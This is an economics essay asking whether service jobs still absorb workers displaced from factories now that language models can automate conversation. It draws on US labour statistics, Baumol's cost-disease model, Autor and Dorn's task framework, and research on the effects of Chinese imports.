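# Is Service Work Still a Refuge from Automation After Language Models?

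## The claim that services take in workers displaced from factories

Service work, such as nursing patients, answering customers' calls, drafting contracts and cleaning offices, produces no physical good. For decades many economists expected it to employ the people whom machines displaced from factories. They also expected it to resist automation, since nobody knew how to reduce serving, caring for and talking to people to a set of instructions. We call these expectations the refuge claim. Employment in the United States seemed to support it between 2000 and 2019, when manufacturing employment fell by about 26% and the number of full-time customer service representatives grew by about 32%.

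The *Wall Street Journal* set those percentages side by side in May 2026, in a report on Phoenix, Arizona, where cheap land and labour had drawn call centres, payroll departments and data-entry offices. GoLocalProv's *Arizona* reprints the opening, and a blog post, MishTalk's *AI Decimates Careers that Were Once a Sure Path to Middle Class*, quotes the report at length. Its argument was that these office jobs had helped replace factory work lost to overseas competition, and that offshoring and AI were now eroding them too. (Foreign competition is a different cause from automation, though a laid-off machinist needs a new job either way.)

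Both percentages match official figures. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 17.3 million manufacturing jobs in 2000 and 12.8 million in 2019. Its *Employed full time* series for customer service representatives, which leaves out part-timers, rose from 1.502 million to 1.977 million over the same years. But because manufacturing started with far more jobs, the percentages make the gain look closer in size to the loss than it was. Factories lost 4.5 million jobs, and customer service added 475,000, roughly a tenth as many.

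The timing fits even less well. Manufacturing employment reached its low of 11.5 million in 2010, when the country had 1.526 million full-time customer service representatives, only 24,000 more than in 2000. By 2014 there were 1.550 million. Nine-tenths of the growth came in the next five years, when factories were hiring again. Someone who lost a factory job in 2003 or 2009 could still have taken a call centre job that someone else had left, but the occupation was hardly growing.

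Judged by total job numbers, services were a much bigger refuge in those years than the call centre. The Economic Policy Institute's *As manufacturing lost about five million jobs in two decades*, a chart built on government data, shows that manufacturing lost 4.7 million jobs from 1998 to 2019 while services gained 28.2 million, six for every one lost. Handley (2024), who counts construction and mining along with services, found that these sectors added 23 million jobs between 2000 and 2022, 9 million of them in health care.

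Totals like these made the refuge claim easy to believe. In a 2018 blog item, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis asked whether the rise of the service economy was bad and answered "Of course not", because automation had freed labour for things like tourism, entertainment and advanced health care. IndustryWeek's *The Post-Industrial Service Economy Isn’t Working for the Middle Class* (2023) quotes that item and disagrees, arguing that factory wages and benefits had given adults with a high school education a way into the middle class. The two positions are less opposed than they look, because the bank was writing about what an economy can produce with its labour and the magazine about what happened to those adults. National totals can't show what happened to them, because a new nursing job offsets a lost machinist's job whether or not the machinist finds work again.

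### Service sector and service occupations

Arguments about the refuge claim often switch between two meanings of "service jobs". The service sector is every industry that does not produce goods, from hospitals and law firms to shops and banks. It accounted for 83% of US nonfarm employment in 2005. Service occupations are a much narrower group of mostly low-paid jobs that assist or care for people in person, such as waiters, cleaners and home health aides. They accounted for 12.9% of hours worked in 2005.

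The economists David Autor and David Dorn insisted on this distinction in a 2013 paper on the growth of low-skill service jobs, and their model of why low-paid employment grew covers only service occupations. Autor told MIT News that technology was, "at present", doing more to eliminate middle-skill activities than low-skill ones. His statement is narrower and more guarded than the usual refuge claim.

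The Economic Policy Institute's chart, for example, labels all services as low-wage. Its title attributes almost 30 million new jobs to "the low-wage service sector". But construction, manufacturing and services together make up 99.2% of the nonfarm jobs behind the chart, so the services bar has to include surgeons and bankers as well as dishwashers.

Customer service representatives mostly work in the service sector, but they are not a service occupation in Autor and Dorn's sense. The Labor Department groups them with office clerks and data-entry keyers, under office and administrative support. The classification matters because economists had one reason for thinking home health aides were safe from computers and a different one for thinking lawyers were, and neither applied very well to customer service representatives.

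### Routine, abstract and manual tasks

Those reasons go back to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which broke jobs down into tasks and examined which of them a computer could perform. The paper called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, such as moving a windshield into place on an assembly line. A task is nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down. The paper drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Most adults can drive through city traffic or read a scrawled cheque, but in 2003 no programmer could specify how they did it.

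Crossing that distinction with a second one, between manual work and work with information, gave four kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Examples | Predicted effect of computers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, information | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service (a bank teller's, for instance) | Substantial substitution |
| Nonroutine, information | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading and selling, managing others | Strong complementarities: computers make the worker more valuable |
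| Routine, manual | Picking, sorting, repetitive assembly | Substantial substitution |
| Nonroutine, manual | Cleaning, truck driving | Little effect either way |

Later economists usually merge the two routine rows and call the other two abstract and manual, which leaves three categories of tasks.

Autor and colleagues also wrote down a small model of where workers go when computers get cheaper. With *R* for routine labour, *N* for nonroutine labour and *C* for computer capital, output is

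Q = (R + C)¹⁻ᵝ Nᵝ

where β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of nonroutine work in production. Computers and routine workers are interchangeable inside the bracket, so the routine wage has to match the price of the computing that would do the same work, and it falls one-for-one with that price. Nonroutine workers gain, because each of them now has more routine input to work with. For a small fall of 1% in the price of computing, the nonroutine wage rises relative to the routine wage by about 1/β percent (2%, if β is one half). Workers who were nearly indifferent between the two kinds of task then switch to the nonroutine kind.

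This model is a simple version of the refuge claim. It assumes that workers can switch tasks whenever the pay makes it worthwhile. Autor and colleagues point out that if workers were bound to their tasks, cheaper computers would not move anyone. The refuge in the model is abstract work, such as management and diagnosis. Autor and colleagues left nonroutine manual tasks out of the equations because they expected computers to have little effect on them, good or bad.

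Their data fit the model on abstract work but show no growth in manual work. They scored occupations by task content, ranked the scores against the 1960 distribution, and tracked the average as employment shifted between occupations. From 1970 to 1998, the average for nonroutine interactive tasks rose by 11.5 percentile points and the average for routine information tasks fell by 8.7. The average for nonroutine manual tasks fell in every decade from 1960 on. This decline is weak evidence about waiters and care aides, because the manual score measured coordination of eye, hand and foot, which is more relevant to bus drivers and ranch hands. The occupational survey behind the score also sampled the service sector sparsely.

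In this scheme, some conversation counted as routine, such as repetitive customer service, and some as nonroutine, such as persuading and selling. "Complex communications" did "not (yet)" lend themselves to computers. The classification depended on whether the exchange could follow a script, because the software of the time needed one. Autor and colleagues reported that speech recognition could pick out words and short phrases but could process only rudimentary conversation. They quoted the computer scientist Patrick Winston on language programs that failed on an idiom, a metaphor or an ungrammatical sentence.

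They also warned against assuming that a machine must copy everything a person does to take over the work. Cash machines had replaced much of what bank tellers did without being able to make polite conversation. A phone menu could likewise give a caller an account balance, but a caller with a muddled complaint still needed a person to work out what had gone wrong. This split between simple requests and muddled ones may explain how an occupation with so much routine work still grew by a third.

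### Language models and AI agents

A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, which developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Further training gets it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, in writing or, with speech added, aloud. The network learns from examples how to handle an idiom or an angry customer, so programmers no longer have to be able to state what people know as rules. Autor and colleagues had mentioned neural networks in a footnote, as a technology under development that had so far played little part in the computer revolution.

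An AI agent is a language model connected to other software and running in a loop. It chooses an action, such as looking up an order, reads the result, and repeats until the job is done. A language model on its own can explain a refund policy, but an agent can also find the purchase, issue the refund and email the receipt, which is usually what the customer wants.

The main technical reason for thinking that conversation was safe from automation was that nobody could write down its rules, and this is no longer a good reason. Service jobs still differ in their exposure, meaning the share of their tasks that a language model could do or greatly speed up. A cleaner's work, for example, depends on the kind of perception and movement that people find easy and computers find hard (Moravec's paradox).

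### Four conditions

The refuge claim is really four claims, and all of them have to hold for services to be a refuge:

1. Displaced workers can enter service jobs.
2. Machines cannot do those jobs.
3. Demand for those jobs grows.
4. Those jobs pay enough to replace what the workers lost.

The claim depends on whether the displaced workers themselves get hired, how far away, and after how long. Customer service jobs looked promising because they were often easy to get and required little training, according to the *Journal* report that MishTalk quotes. But many people seem to have found no work at all. In research summarised by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, economists made an initial estimate that the decline of manufacturing accounted for between a third and a half of the fall in employment rates among Americans aged 21 to 55 from 2000 to 2017.

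The condition that language models affect most directly is whether machines can do the work, and a falling headcount is poor evidence about it. The number of customer service representatives in metropolitan Phoenix dropped by 26% over a recent four-year span, but the same report attributes part of the city's losses to offshoring, and a job can move to India without any machine being able to do it. Headcount can also fall when a machine can do only part of the job. If an AI agent can handle half of all calls, a company needs fewer people unless the number of calls rises enough to make up the difference.

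Service jobs that haven't been automated can still stop taking in workers if demand for the service doesn't grow. Restaurants, for example, hire more waiters only if people eat out more. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) found that employment growth in low-paid service jobs had stalled, and that the US labour market was no longer polarizing, or growing at both ends while the middle shrank. Low-paid and middle-paid employment had both declined, and only highly paid employment had grown. This weakens the refuge claim for low-paid service occupations, but not for highly paid services such as surgery.

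Customer service employment has also fallen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2.157 million full-time representatives at the peak in 2023 and 1.928 million in 2025, fewer than in 2019. According to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, customer service representatives had some of the largest job losses among 18 occupations that the bureau had identified as exposed to AI. Employment in the group fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while overall employment rose by 0.8%. Excluding medical secretaries, who are in demand because of the health care boom, employment in the group fell by 1.6%.

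Whether service work is a refuge for displaced factory workers also depends on how its pay compares with that of their old jobs. The *Journal* noted that customer service generally paid better than retail or fast food, but the Becker Friedman Institute summary describes manufacturing wages as relatively high for many workers. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* series on earnings, the median full-time customer service representative made $492 a week in 2000 and $693 in 2019, a rise of 41%. Consumer prices rose by about 48% over the same period, so median pay in this growing occupation bought slightly less in 2019 than in 2000. Between 2023 and 2025 the median rose from $828 to $934 while the number of full-time representatives fell by about a tenth. Perhaps the calls that still reach a person are harder, so the work pays more, or perhaps the lowest-paid jobs were cut first.

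## Why jobs moved from goods to services

Pay in a service job can rise for decades even if the workers get no more done in an hour. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) explains why with a model that also accounts for some of the movement of jobs into services. Baumol's most extreme example was a half-hour piece for horn quintet, which takes two and a half hours of labour to perform. An ensemble could reduce the labour by playing faster or dropping a horn, but critics would object to the performance.

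Baumol sorted economic activities by the role labour plays in them. In manufacturing, labour is a means to a product. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours went into it, so the manufacturer can keep reducing those hours. In teaching, people judge quality partly by the amount of labour, which is why they worry about class sizes. If a teacher took on 100 pupils instead of 25, measured productivity would quadruple, but parents would object. Baumol expected productivity to rise year after year in manufacturing but only occasionally in activities like teaching.

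### Two sectors and one wage

The model has a stagnant sector, where output per hour never changes, and a growing sector, where output per hour rises at a constant rate *r*. Write L₁ for the labour in the stagnant sector, L₂ for the labour in the growing sector, and *a* and *b* for constants. At time *t* the two outputs are

Y₁ = aL₁

Y₂ = bL₂eʳᵗ

Baumol ignored all costs except wages. He also assumed that both sectors pay the same wage, and that this wage rises in step with productivity in the growing sector, so that at time *t* it equals Weʳᵗ. Dividing each sector's wage bill by its output gives the cost of one unit:

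C₁ = WeʳᵗL₁ / aL₁ = (W/a)eʳᵗ

C₂ = WeʳᵗL₂ / bL₂eʳᵗ = W/b

In the growing sector, higher productivity offsets the higher wage, so the unit cost stays the same. In the stagnant sector, nothing offsets the higher wage, so the unit cost rises at rate *r* for as long as the growth continues. If *r* is 2%, a concert costs twice as much to put on after 35 years, with the same number of musicians playing the same piece. This is the Baumol effect, in which productivity growth in one part of the economy raises wages and prices in another part that has had none.

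The exact path of wages doesn't matter much here because the common wage cancels out of the cost ratio C₁/C₂, which equals (b/a)eʳᵗ.

Baumol's assumption that both sectors pay the same wage matters here. He justified it by arguing that workers can move between jobs in the long run, so a sector that fell far behind on pay would eventually lose its staff. This is a big assumption for the refuge claim because it takes for granted two of the four conditions, that workers can get into service jobs and that pay there keeps up. The lagging pay of customer service representatives suggests that wages in one part of the economy can trail those in another for a long time.

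### How easily buyers switch

Rising costs don't automatically bring workers into the stagnant sector, since they can also drive its customers away. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, *s*, which measures how readily buyers switch between the two outputs when their relative price changes. If prices equal costs and A is a constant, relative demand is

Y₁/Y₂ = A(C₁/C₂)⁻ˢ

For example, if *s* is 0.5, a 10% rise in the price of concerts relative to manufactured goods reduces the number of concerts relative to those goods by about 5%.

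To get from outputs to jobs, divide one production equation by the other and rearrange:

L₁/L₂ = (b/a)eʳᵗ × Y₁/Y₂

If buyers kept the same mix of concerts and goods, the ratio of concert labour to factory labour would have to grow at rate *r*, because factories need fewer and fewer people for their part of the mix. But buyers do switch, and Y₁/Y₂ falls at rate *sr*. Substituting the demand equation and the cost ratio gives

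L₁/L₂ = A(b/a)¹⁻ˢ e⁽¹⁻ˢ⁾ʳᵗ

so the ratio of stagnant-sector labour to growing-sector labour grows at rate (1 − s)r.

Baumol worked out only two cases of this rule. If *s* is 1, the labour ratio stays constant, and if the mix of outputs is fixed (*s* = 0), the ratio grows at the full rate *r*. *Structural change in a multi-sector model of growth* (Ngai and Pissarides, 2007) extended the analysis to many sectors and added capital. In this model, when the elasticity is below 1, labour producing consumption goods gradually moves to the sector with the slowest productivity growth, until almost all of it is there.

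Suppose that *r* is 2% and each sector starts with half the workers. If the elasticity *s* is 0.5, the labour ratio grows by 1% a year and reaches about 1.65 after 50 years, so 62% of workers are then in the stagnant sector. Other elasticities give very different results.

| Elasticity of substitution | Yearly growth of the labour ratio | Stagnant sector's share of labour after 50 years | Change in the stagnant sector's output |
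|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 73% | up 46% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 62% | up 24% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | none |
| 1.5 | −1% | 38% | down 24% |
| 2 | −2% | 27% | down 46% |

In the 0.5 case, the growing sector loses about a quarter of its workers and still doubles its output. This is roughly what people mean when they say services absorb the labour that factories no longer need.

When *s* is above 1, workers leave the stagnant sector because buyers abandon it faster than its relative need for labour grows. Being hard to automate then reduces its employment. Butlers, for example, are about as hard to automate as home health aides, but there are far fewer butlers than there used to be. Baumol's examples included hand-worked furniture, made-to-measure clothes and large stately houses, which had become too expensive to run even for many of the wealthy. Theatres kept raising their prices and losing their audiences.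 He thought retailing and higher education were safer, because shoppers need some kind of shop and families were paying ever larger tuition fees for degrees that led to attractive jobs.

The model also implies that economic growth slows if people insist on a fixed mix of the two outputs. The economy's growth rate at any moment then equals *r* multiplied by the share of workers still in the growing sector. Starting from an even split, with *r* at 2%, growth falls from 1% a year to about 0.54% after 50 years.

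### Prices and output since 1948

Nordhaus (2006), in *Baumol's Diseases*, tested these predictions on data for American industries from 1948 to 2001. Industries with stagnant technology had rising relative prices and falling relative output, and their growing share of the economy lowered overall productivity growth. For each percentage point by which an industry's yearly productivity growth lagged behind another's, its prices rose about one point a year faster, which is very close to what Baumol's equations predict. Its real output grew about three-quarters of a point slower.

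These two numbers allow a rough guess at *s*. In the model, the relative price rises at rate *r* and relative output falls at rate *sr*, so *s* would be about 0.75. Labour would then move towards stagnant industries at only a quarter of the productivity gap, and in the 50-year example those industries would end up with 56% of workers instead of 62%. The guess ignores income growth, which also affects output, but it suggests that the price mechanism is real and moves labour fairly slowly.

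The evidence on jobs is more mixed than the evidence on prices. Nordhaus found that hours and employment grew more slowly in industries with faster technological progress, but only outside manufacturing. One possible reason is that manufactured products often compete closely with each other and with imports. A factory that cuts its costs can take customers from its rivals, so *s* is high for that factory even if people rarely give up haircuts to buy more shoes.

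*Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, a 2023 review article, also discusses a measurement problem, among other challenges to the model. Statisticians usually calculate real output by dividing an industry's revenue by a price index. If hospital care improves and the index doesn't capture the improvement, it overstates price growth and understates productivity growth by the same amount. Slow productivity growth and fast price growth would then appear together in the data even without a Baumol effect. This could explain some of the one-for-one match, but hardly a pattern across the whole economy over half a century.

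Economists disagree about Baumol's argument. Chicago Booth Review's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* prints comments from economists polled on it. Pete Klenow of Stanford strongly agreed, because the inverse relation between productivity and prices "jumps out at you" from the data. David Cutler of Harvard was uncertain, because the argument applies to sectors without technological change and health care has had a lot of it. Nordhaus disagreed, because the result could go either way depending on the demand for labour.

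### What richer households buy

In the basic model, people change the mix of things they buy only when relative prices change. But productivity growth also makes people richer, and rich households buy a different mix of things than poor ones. Food is the classic example. In his 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas notes that about 40% of the American workforce was in farming in 1900 and less than 2% is today, although Americans eat at least as much as they did then. Food got cheaper and people got richer, but people can eat only so much.

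Income elasticity measures how fast spending on something grows as income grows. If it is above 1, as for restaurant meals or private tutoring, that item's share of total spending rises with income. Baumol noted in passing that a stagnant sector could keep its share of output if demand for it were income elastic enough. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, tried to measure how much of the movement of workers from goods to services this income effect explains.

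Their equation for jobs in services relative to jobs in manufacturing extends the (1 − s)r rule:

log(Lₛ/Lₘ) = (1 − s) log(Pₛ/Pₘ) + (1 − s)(ε − 1) log C + constant

Lₛ and Lₘ are employment in services and manufacturing, Pₛ and Pₘ are their prices, and C is real consumption per person. The price term is Baumol's mechanism, since a relative price growing at rate *r* makes the labour ratio grow at (1 − s)r. The consumption term is the income effect, where ε measures how strongly demand for services responds to rising consumption, compared with demand for manufactured goods. If ε were 1, this term would vanish and only prices would move people into services.

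Comin and colleagues estimated the equation on 39 countries, from Ghana and India to the United States, with an average of 42 years of data for each. Their estimate of *s* was about 0.5 to 0.6 for the full set of countries and below 1 in every group of countries they tried, so the 0.5 in the 50-year example is plausible. Their estimate of ε for services was above 1, which means that rising incomes moved employment towards services in addition to any effect of prices.

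Comin and colleagues found a similar pattern among American households surveyed between 1999 and 2010. When the average household's total spending rose by 10%, its spending on food at home rose by about 3.7%, on manufactured goods by 8.3% and on services by 12%. However, "services" in this survey include housing, utilities and television subscriptions, none of which needs many extra workers when a household spends more. A family that moves to a more expensive flat, for example, spends more on services without creating work for waiters or nurses. Comin and colleagues also found large differences in income elasticity within services when they split the economy into finer categories.

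In their accounting for the 39 countries, income growth was clearly the larger force. The model predicts how the ratio of service to manufacturing employment changed within each country. Price changes alone would account for 27% of the variation in those predicted changes, and income growth alone for 84%. The two figures add up to more than 100% because prices and incomes did not move independently, but even if the whole overlap is credited to prices, income growth accounts for at least 73%. For agriculture relative to manufacturing, price changes accounted for only 2%.

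Imas's essay gives a slightly higher figure, attributing over 75% of structural change to income effects. Comin and colleagues gave the same figure in a 2019 revision of their working paper but had lowered it to over 73% by June 2020. The abstract of the published article says "the bulk" and gives no number. Both figures are shares of the within-country movement that the model predicts. The full model reproduced 57% of the variation in the ratio of service to manufacturing employment, and part of that 57% reflects permanent differences between countries.

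The split also depends on how one models demand. The economist Timo Boppart, using American data, found that prices and incomes contributed about equally. His model assumes that buyers become less responsive to the price of services as the economy grows, and Comin and colleagues found that this difference from their own model greatly affects the result. In their data, price changes accounted for more of the shift among the mostly rich countries of the OECD (36% for services relative to manufacturing) than in the full sample. Rising incomes probably explain most of the shift, but these models are not reliable enough to give a precise percentage.

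The distinction matters for the refuge claim because the price mechanism stops if productivity starts growing as fast in services as in goods, while the income effect continues as long as people keep getting richer. Factory automation can trigger both. When washing machines get cheaper, haircuts become more expensive by comparison, but buyers also have more money left to spend on them.

The income effect weakens as a country gets richer, though, because once services make up most of what people buy, spending on them can't grow much faster than total spending. Comin and colleagues put the income elasticity of services at 1.29 in Tanzania in 2000 and at 1.04 in the Netherlands.

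### Cheap computers and low-paid services

Baumol's model and the one by Comin and colleagues have only one kind of worker, so they don't distinguish a machinist who becomes a surgeon from one who becomes a cleaner. They can explain why the service sector grew, but not why its low-paid occupations did. Those occupations' share of American working hours was flat or falling for three decades before 1980, then rose by 30% from 1980 to 2005, from 9.9% to 12.9%.

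*The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (Autor and Dorn, 2013) explains this growth by combining consumers' tastes with the falling cost of automating routine tasks. Its model includes manual work such as cleaning and waiting tables, unlike the 2003 model of Autor, Levy and Murnane. In the 2013 model, low-skilled workers can do routine work producing goods or provide services in person, while high-skilled workers do abstract work.

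Goods production in the model uses high-skilled labour H and a combined routine input X, which comes partly from routine workers and partly from computers:

G = H¹⁻ᶿXᶿ

Here θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of routine input. Computers and routine workers are substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution *m* above 1. Services use only low-skilled labour, so their output is proportional to the number of people providing them.

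Now let computers get cheaper, so that firms buy more of them and X rises by 1%. Output of goods rises by θ%. Services become scarce relative to goods, and their relative price rises by θ/s percent, where *s* is again the elasticity with which consumers switch between goods and services. The pay of service workers, measured in goods, rises by the same θ/s percent. (This holds once computers supply most of the routine input.) Meanwhile the pay of routine workers changes by θ − 1 + 1/m percent, because they have more output to contribute to but also more competition from machines. Low-skilled workers move into services if

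θ/s > θ − 1 + 1/m

The condition holds if computers replace routine workers more easily than consumers replace services with goods, that is, if *m* exceeds *s*. People often shorten the condition to this requirement, which is stricter than necessary. For example, if θ is 0.5 and *m* is 1.5, workers move into services as long as *s* is below 3. If *s* is 1 or less, the condition holds whatever the other two numbers are. When the condition holds, nearly all low-skilled workers end up in services in the long run, as computing becomes almost free.

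The move's effect on inequality also depends on *s*. High-skilled pay rises by θ%, in line with goods output, and service pay rises by θ/s percent. If *s* is exactly 1, they rise together and routine pay lags behind both. If *s* is above 1, it can still make sense for all low-skilled workers to move into services, even though their pay falls further and further behind that of managers and engineers.

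Autor and Dorn tested the theory by comparing places. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people tend to live and work, and measured the share of each zone's 1980 employment in jobs heavy in routine tasks. If cheap computers caused the growth of service occupations, the zones with the most routine work to automate should have changed the most.

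Autor and Dorn found that commuting zones that had specialised in routine work adopted more information technology and moved more of their low-skilled labour into service occupations. Earnings there grew more at the top and bottom of the distribution than in the middle, and skilled workers moved there in greater numbers. A zone's job mix in 1980 might reflect a temporary local boom, so they also predicted each zone's routine share from its industries in 1950, well before cheap computers, and got similar results. The pattern also held when they accounted for competing explanations such as offshoring.

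This is much better evidence than a national trend because it compares 722 places with different starting points instead of following one country over 25 years. The mechanism is still somewhat uncertain. The skilled newcomers needed restaurants, cleaners and childcare, so some of the new service jobs may have come from their spending rather than from low-skilled workers choosing directly between routine and service work. Like the national totals, the data can't show whether the displaced workers themselves took the new jobs.

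Service occupations also grew only modestly. Their share of working hours rose by three percentage points in 25 years, within a service sector that already accounted for most employment. Growth in low-paid service jobs has since stalled, as Deming and colleagues found, even though computers kept getting cheaper.

### The assumption about technology in services

Baumol's model and Autor and Dorn's both depend on technology doing very little for services. In Baumol's equations, service output per unit of labour, *a*, is constant. In Autor and Dorn's, computers are used to produce goods but not services. Comin and colleagues allow service productivity to grow, but they assume that labour's share of revenue in each sector stays fixed, so workers receive a constant fraction of any extra spending on services.

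This was a reasonable simplification for most of the period they studied, but it was never exactly true, as Baumol admitted. He called the difference between the two kinds of activity a matter of degree, and conceded that the mass media had produced close substitutes for live performance with spectacular gains in productivity. Shops had also gained from self-service, supermarkets and prewrapped goods, but he regarded such gains as occasional and thought that an activity "in the nature of a service" could not keep producing them the way a factory does.

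If service productivity keeps growing at a rate *q*, the labour ratio grows at (1 − *s*)(*r* − *q*) instead of (1 − *s*)*r*. With *s* below 1, the price mechanism moves workers out of services once *q* exceeds *r*.

Whether *q* can stay high in a service depends partly on whether people are paying for the labour itself or using it only as a means to something else. Baumol drew this distinction, but he applied it to whole industries, and many services fit it badly. Parents care how many hours of a teacher's attention their child gets, but someone phoning a shop about a refund for an air conditioner probably cares as little about the labour in the call as about the labour in the air conditioner.

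## Whether displaced factory workers moved into service jobs

Job totals alone don't show whether displaced factory workers moved into service jobs. Suppose a town's factory cuts 200 jobs over ten years and its hospital adds 200. The factory may have laid off 200 machinists, who retrained and went to work at the hospital. Or the machinists may never have worked again, and the hospital hired nurses from out of town. Or the factory may have laid off nobody and not replaced 200 people who retired, so school leavers who would once have gone to the factory went to the hospital instead. Services took in displaced workers only in the first case.

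Researchers can tell these cases apart only by following individual workers between jobs. Neither the national totals nor Autor and Dorn's comparison of commuting zones did this. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed American workers from 2000 to 2019, as imports from China grew. The places hit hardest eventually gained more jobs than they had lost, but former factory workers accounted for very little of the gain.

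The number of jobs in a place can therefore recover to what it would have been without the shock, even if an individual worker's employment and pay do not.

### How to separate places from people

Autor and colleagues used a Census Bureau database that links nearly every private-sector employee in 43 states to an employer, year by year. They added each worker's age, birthplace and race, and some workers' education, from census and survey files. They could see, for example, whether someone on a furniture maker's payroll in 2000 was on a hospital's payroll in 2019, and whether the hospital was in the same commuting zone as the furniture maker.

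They also needed a measure of how hard the imports hit each zone. For every manufacturing industry, they took the growth in Chinese imports between 2000 and 2007 and divided it by the size of the American market for that product. They then weighted the industries by their shares of the zone's jobs in 2000 and added them up:

exposure = Σ (industry's share of local jobs × import growth as a share of the US market)

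If furniture makers employ 5% of a zone's workers, and furniture imports from China grow by 20% of the American market, furniture adds one percentage point to the zone's exposure.

Imports can also rise because Americans want more furniture, which would be good for local factories. To isolate the part that came from China's growing capacity, Autor and colleagues used China's exports to eight other rich countries to predict American imports from China. They also controlled for the overall share of manufacturing in each zone, so they compared places that made different things, such as furniture and cars, rather than factory towns with university towns.

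The researchers tracked places by counting jobs. To track people, they split each change in the number of jobs into flows of workers: between manufacturing and other local employers, between zones, in and out of work, and in and out of the 18 to 64 age range. These flows add up exactly to the change in jobs.

Their estimates compare an average zone with one whose exposure was one standard deviation higher (the "more exposed zone" from here on). They don't measure how many jobs the whole country gained or lost, because a shock that affected every zone equally would not show up in a comparison between zones.

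### Who filled the new jobs

By 2010, the more exposed zone had lost 0.8 more manufacturing jobs than the average zone for every 100 working-age residents in 2000. Jobs outside manufacturing, most of which are in services, had offset about 60% of this loss. After 2010, these jobs grew quickly while manufacturing continued to shrink.

| Change from 2000 to 2019, compared with the average zone | Per 100 working-age residents in 2000 |
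|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −1.38 |
| Jobs outside manufacturing | +3.49 |
| All jobs | +2.11 |
| Net moves by local workers from manufacturing to other local jobs | 0.20 |

The loss of 1.38 is about one manufacturing job in seven. Net moves out of manufacturing equalled only 14% of that loss and 6% of the growth in other jobs.

More than half of the job gains were in health and education, followed by retail, restaurants and hotels. People who had been under 18 in 2000 contributed extra jobs outside manufacturing equal to 70% of the net gain. The other large source was adults with no recorded job in 2000, mainly immigrants taking their first American job. Women accounted for about three-quarters of the overall gain in employment, and college graduates for about nine-tenths. Almost all the net losses were among US-born white and Black workers without a college degree.

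Employment as a share of the population didn't recover in the same way. It was 1.4 percentage points lower in the more exposed zone in 2010 and still about one point lower in 2019, although the later estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The number of jobs had grown, but the working-age population had grown faster.

Some of that growth might have happened without the imports. When Autor and colleagues allowed for the zones' earlier population trends, the estimated effect on the working-age population fell from about 5% to 3%. The gain of 3.49 jobs may therefore overstate the effect of trade. But the exposed zones' populations grew relatively slowly in the early 2000s and sped up only around 2010, so a steady trend from before the shock can't explain the whole pattern.

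It's also unclear why places that had lost their exports would need so many more service workers. Autor and colleagues suggest that former factory workers stayed and grew old there. Once they retired, Social Security and Medicare brought in federal money, much of it for health care, and younger people moved in to provide the care. If this is right, some displaced factory workers helped services grow because they needed care.

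### What happened to the factory workers

The 14% figure measures only the additional moves into service jobs that imports caused. It is not the share of laid-off factory workers who found a service job. People also left factories for service jobs in the average zone, and the comparison excludes those moves.

Many factory jobs also disappeared without displacing anyone. More than half of the manufacturing decline in the more exposed zone came from young people not entering factory work. A 19-year-old who takes a supermarket job because the local plant isn't hiring hasn't been displaced, though they have lost an opportunity and possibly a good deal of pay.

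For this reason Autor and colleagues also looked separately at people who were already working in manufacturing in 2000, whether or not they later lost their jobs. Among those still of working age in 2019, they found these differences for every 100 workers who had started in the more exposed zone:

- 1.2 fewer worked in manufacturing in the same zone.
- 1.6 fewer worked in another zone.
- 2.5 more worked outside manufacturing in the same zone.

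Together these leave about 0.3 fewer people in work, compared with nearly one fewer in 2010. So local services hired some former factory workers. The 2.5 additional workers are a noticeable share of factory workers but a tiny share of all the people local services hired.

This comparison probably makes the outcome look better than it was. Anyone aged 46 or over in 2000 had passed 64 by 2019 and dropped out of the count, and more than half of manufacturing workers in 2000 were at least 40. Someone who was jobless for most of the 2000s but had work in 2019 also counts as employed.

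The new jobs also tended to pay less. Some industries pay more than others for the same worker. In 2000, 84% of manufacturing employees worked in industries with above-average pay in this sense, compared with 39% of other employees. The employment rate of factory workers who started in those better-paying industries had recovered by 2019, but more of them worked in industries that paid less. Imports also made workers in the middle third of the national earnings distribution more likely to fall into the bottom third and less likely to reach the top third. Employment among factory workers who had been in the top third fell during the first decade and then almost fully recovered.

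Workers in the more exposed zone became less likely to take a job elsewhere, although economists had expected people to leave places that lost jobs. Service jobs in other regions are of little use to displaced factory workers who can't or won't move. Family ties, the cost of moving and cheaper local housing might explain why workers stayed, or the places they would have moved to might have been struggling too. Autor and colleagues couldn't determine which explanation was right.

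### Firms and regions that shifted to services

In *The China Shock Revisited*, Bloom, Handley and colleagues (2024) studied the same imports using different records, which cover nearly all private workplaces outside farming and show which firm owns each one. Between 1997 and 2007, places more exposed to these imports lost more manufacturing jobs and gained more service jobs. On average, the gains in service jobs roughly offset the losses in manufacturing.

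Much of the shift from manufacturing to services took place inside firms. About 80% of the manufacturing jobs lost to Chinese imports were at firms that were adding service jobs at the same time, though not necessarily in the same town. Some plants stayed open but stopped manufacturing. A plant that had made electrical goods might start designing and wholesaling them while a supplier in China made them. Such plants then counted as services, and these switches account for 40% of the manufacturing jobs lost to Chinese imports.

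The effects differed greatly between regions. In places where many people had college degrees, including much of the West Coast and many large cities, the average import shock reduced total employment by an estimated 0.21% a year through manufacturing and raised it by an estimated 0.74% through services. In less educated places that depended heavily on manufacturing, mostly in the Midwest and South, the loss was the same size but the gain was only 0.29%. Bloom and colleagues found that plants switched to services almost exclusively in the more educated places.

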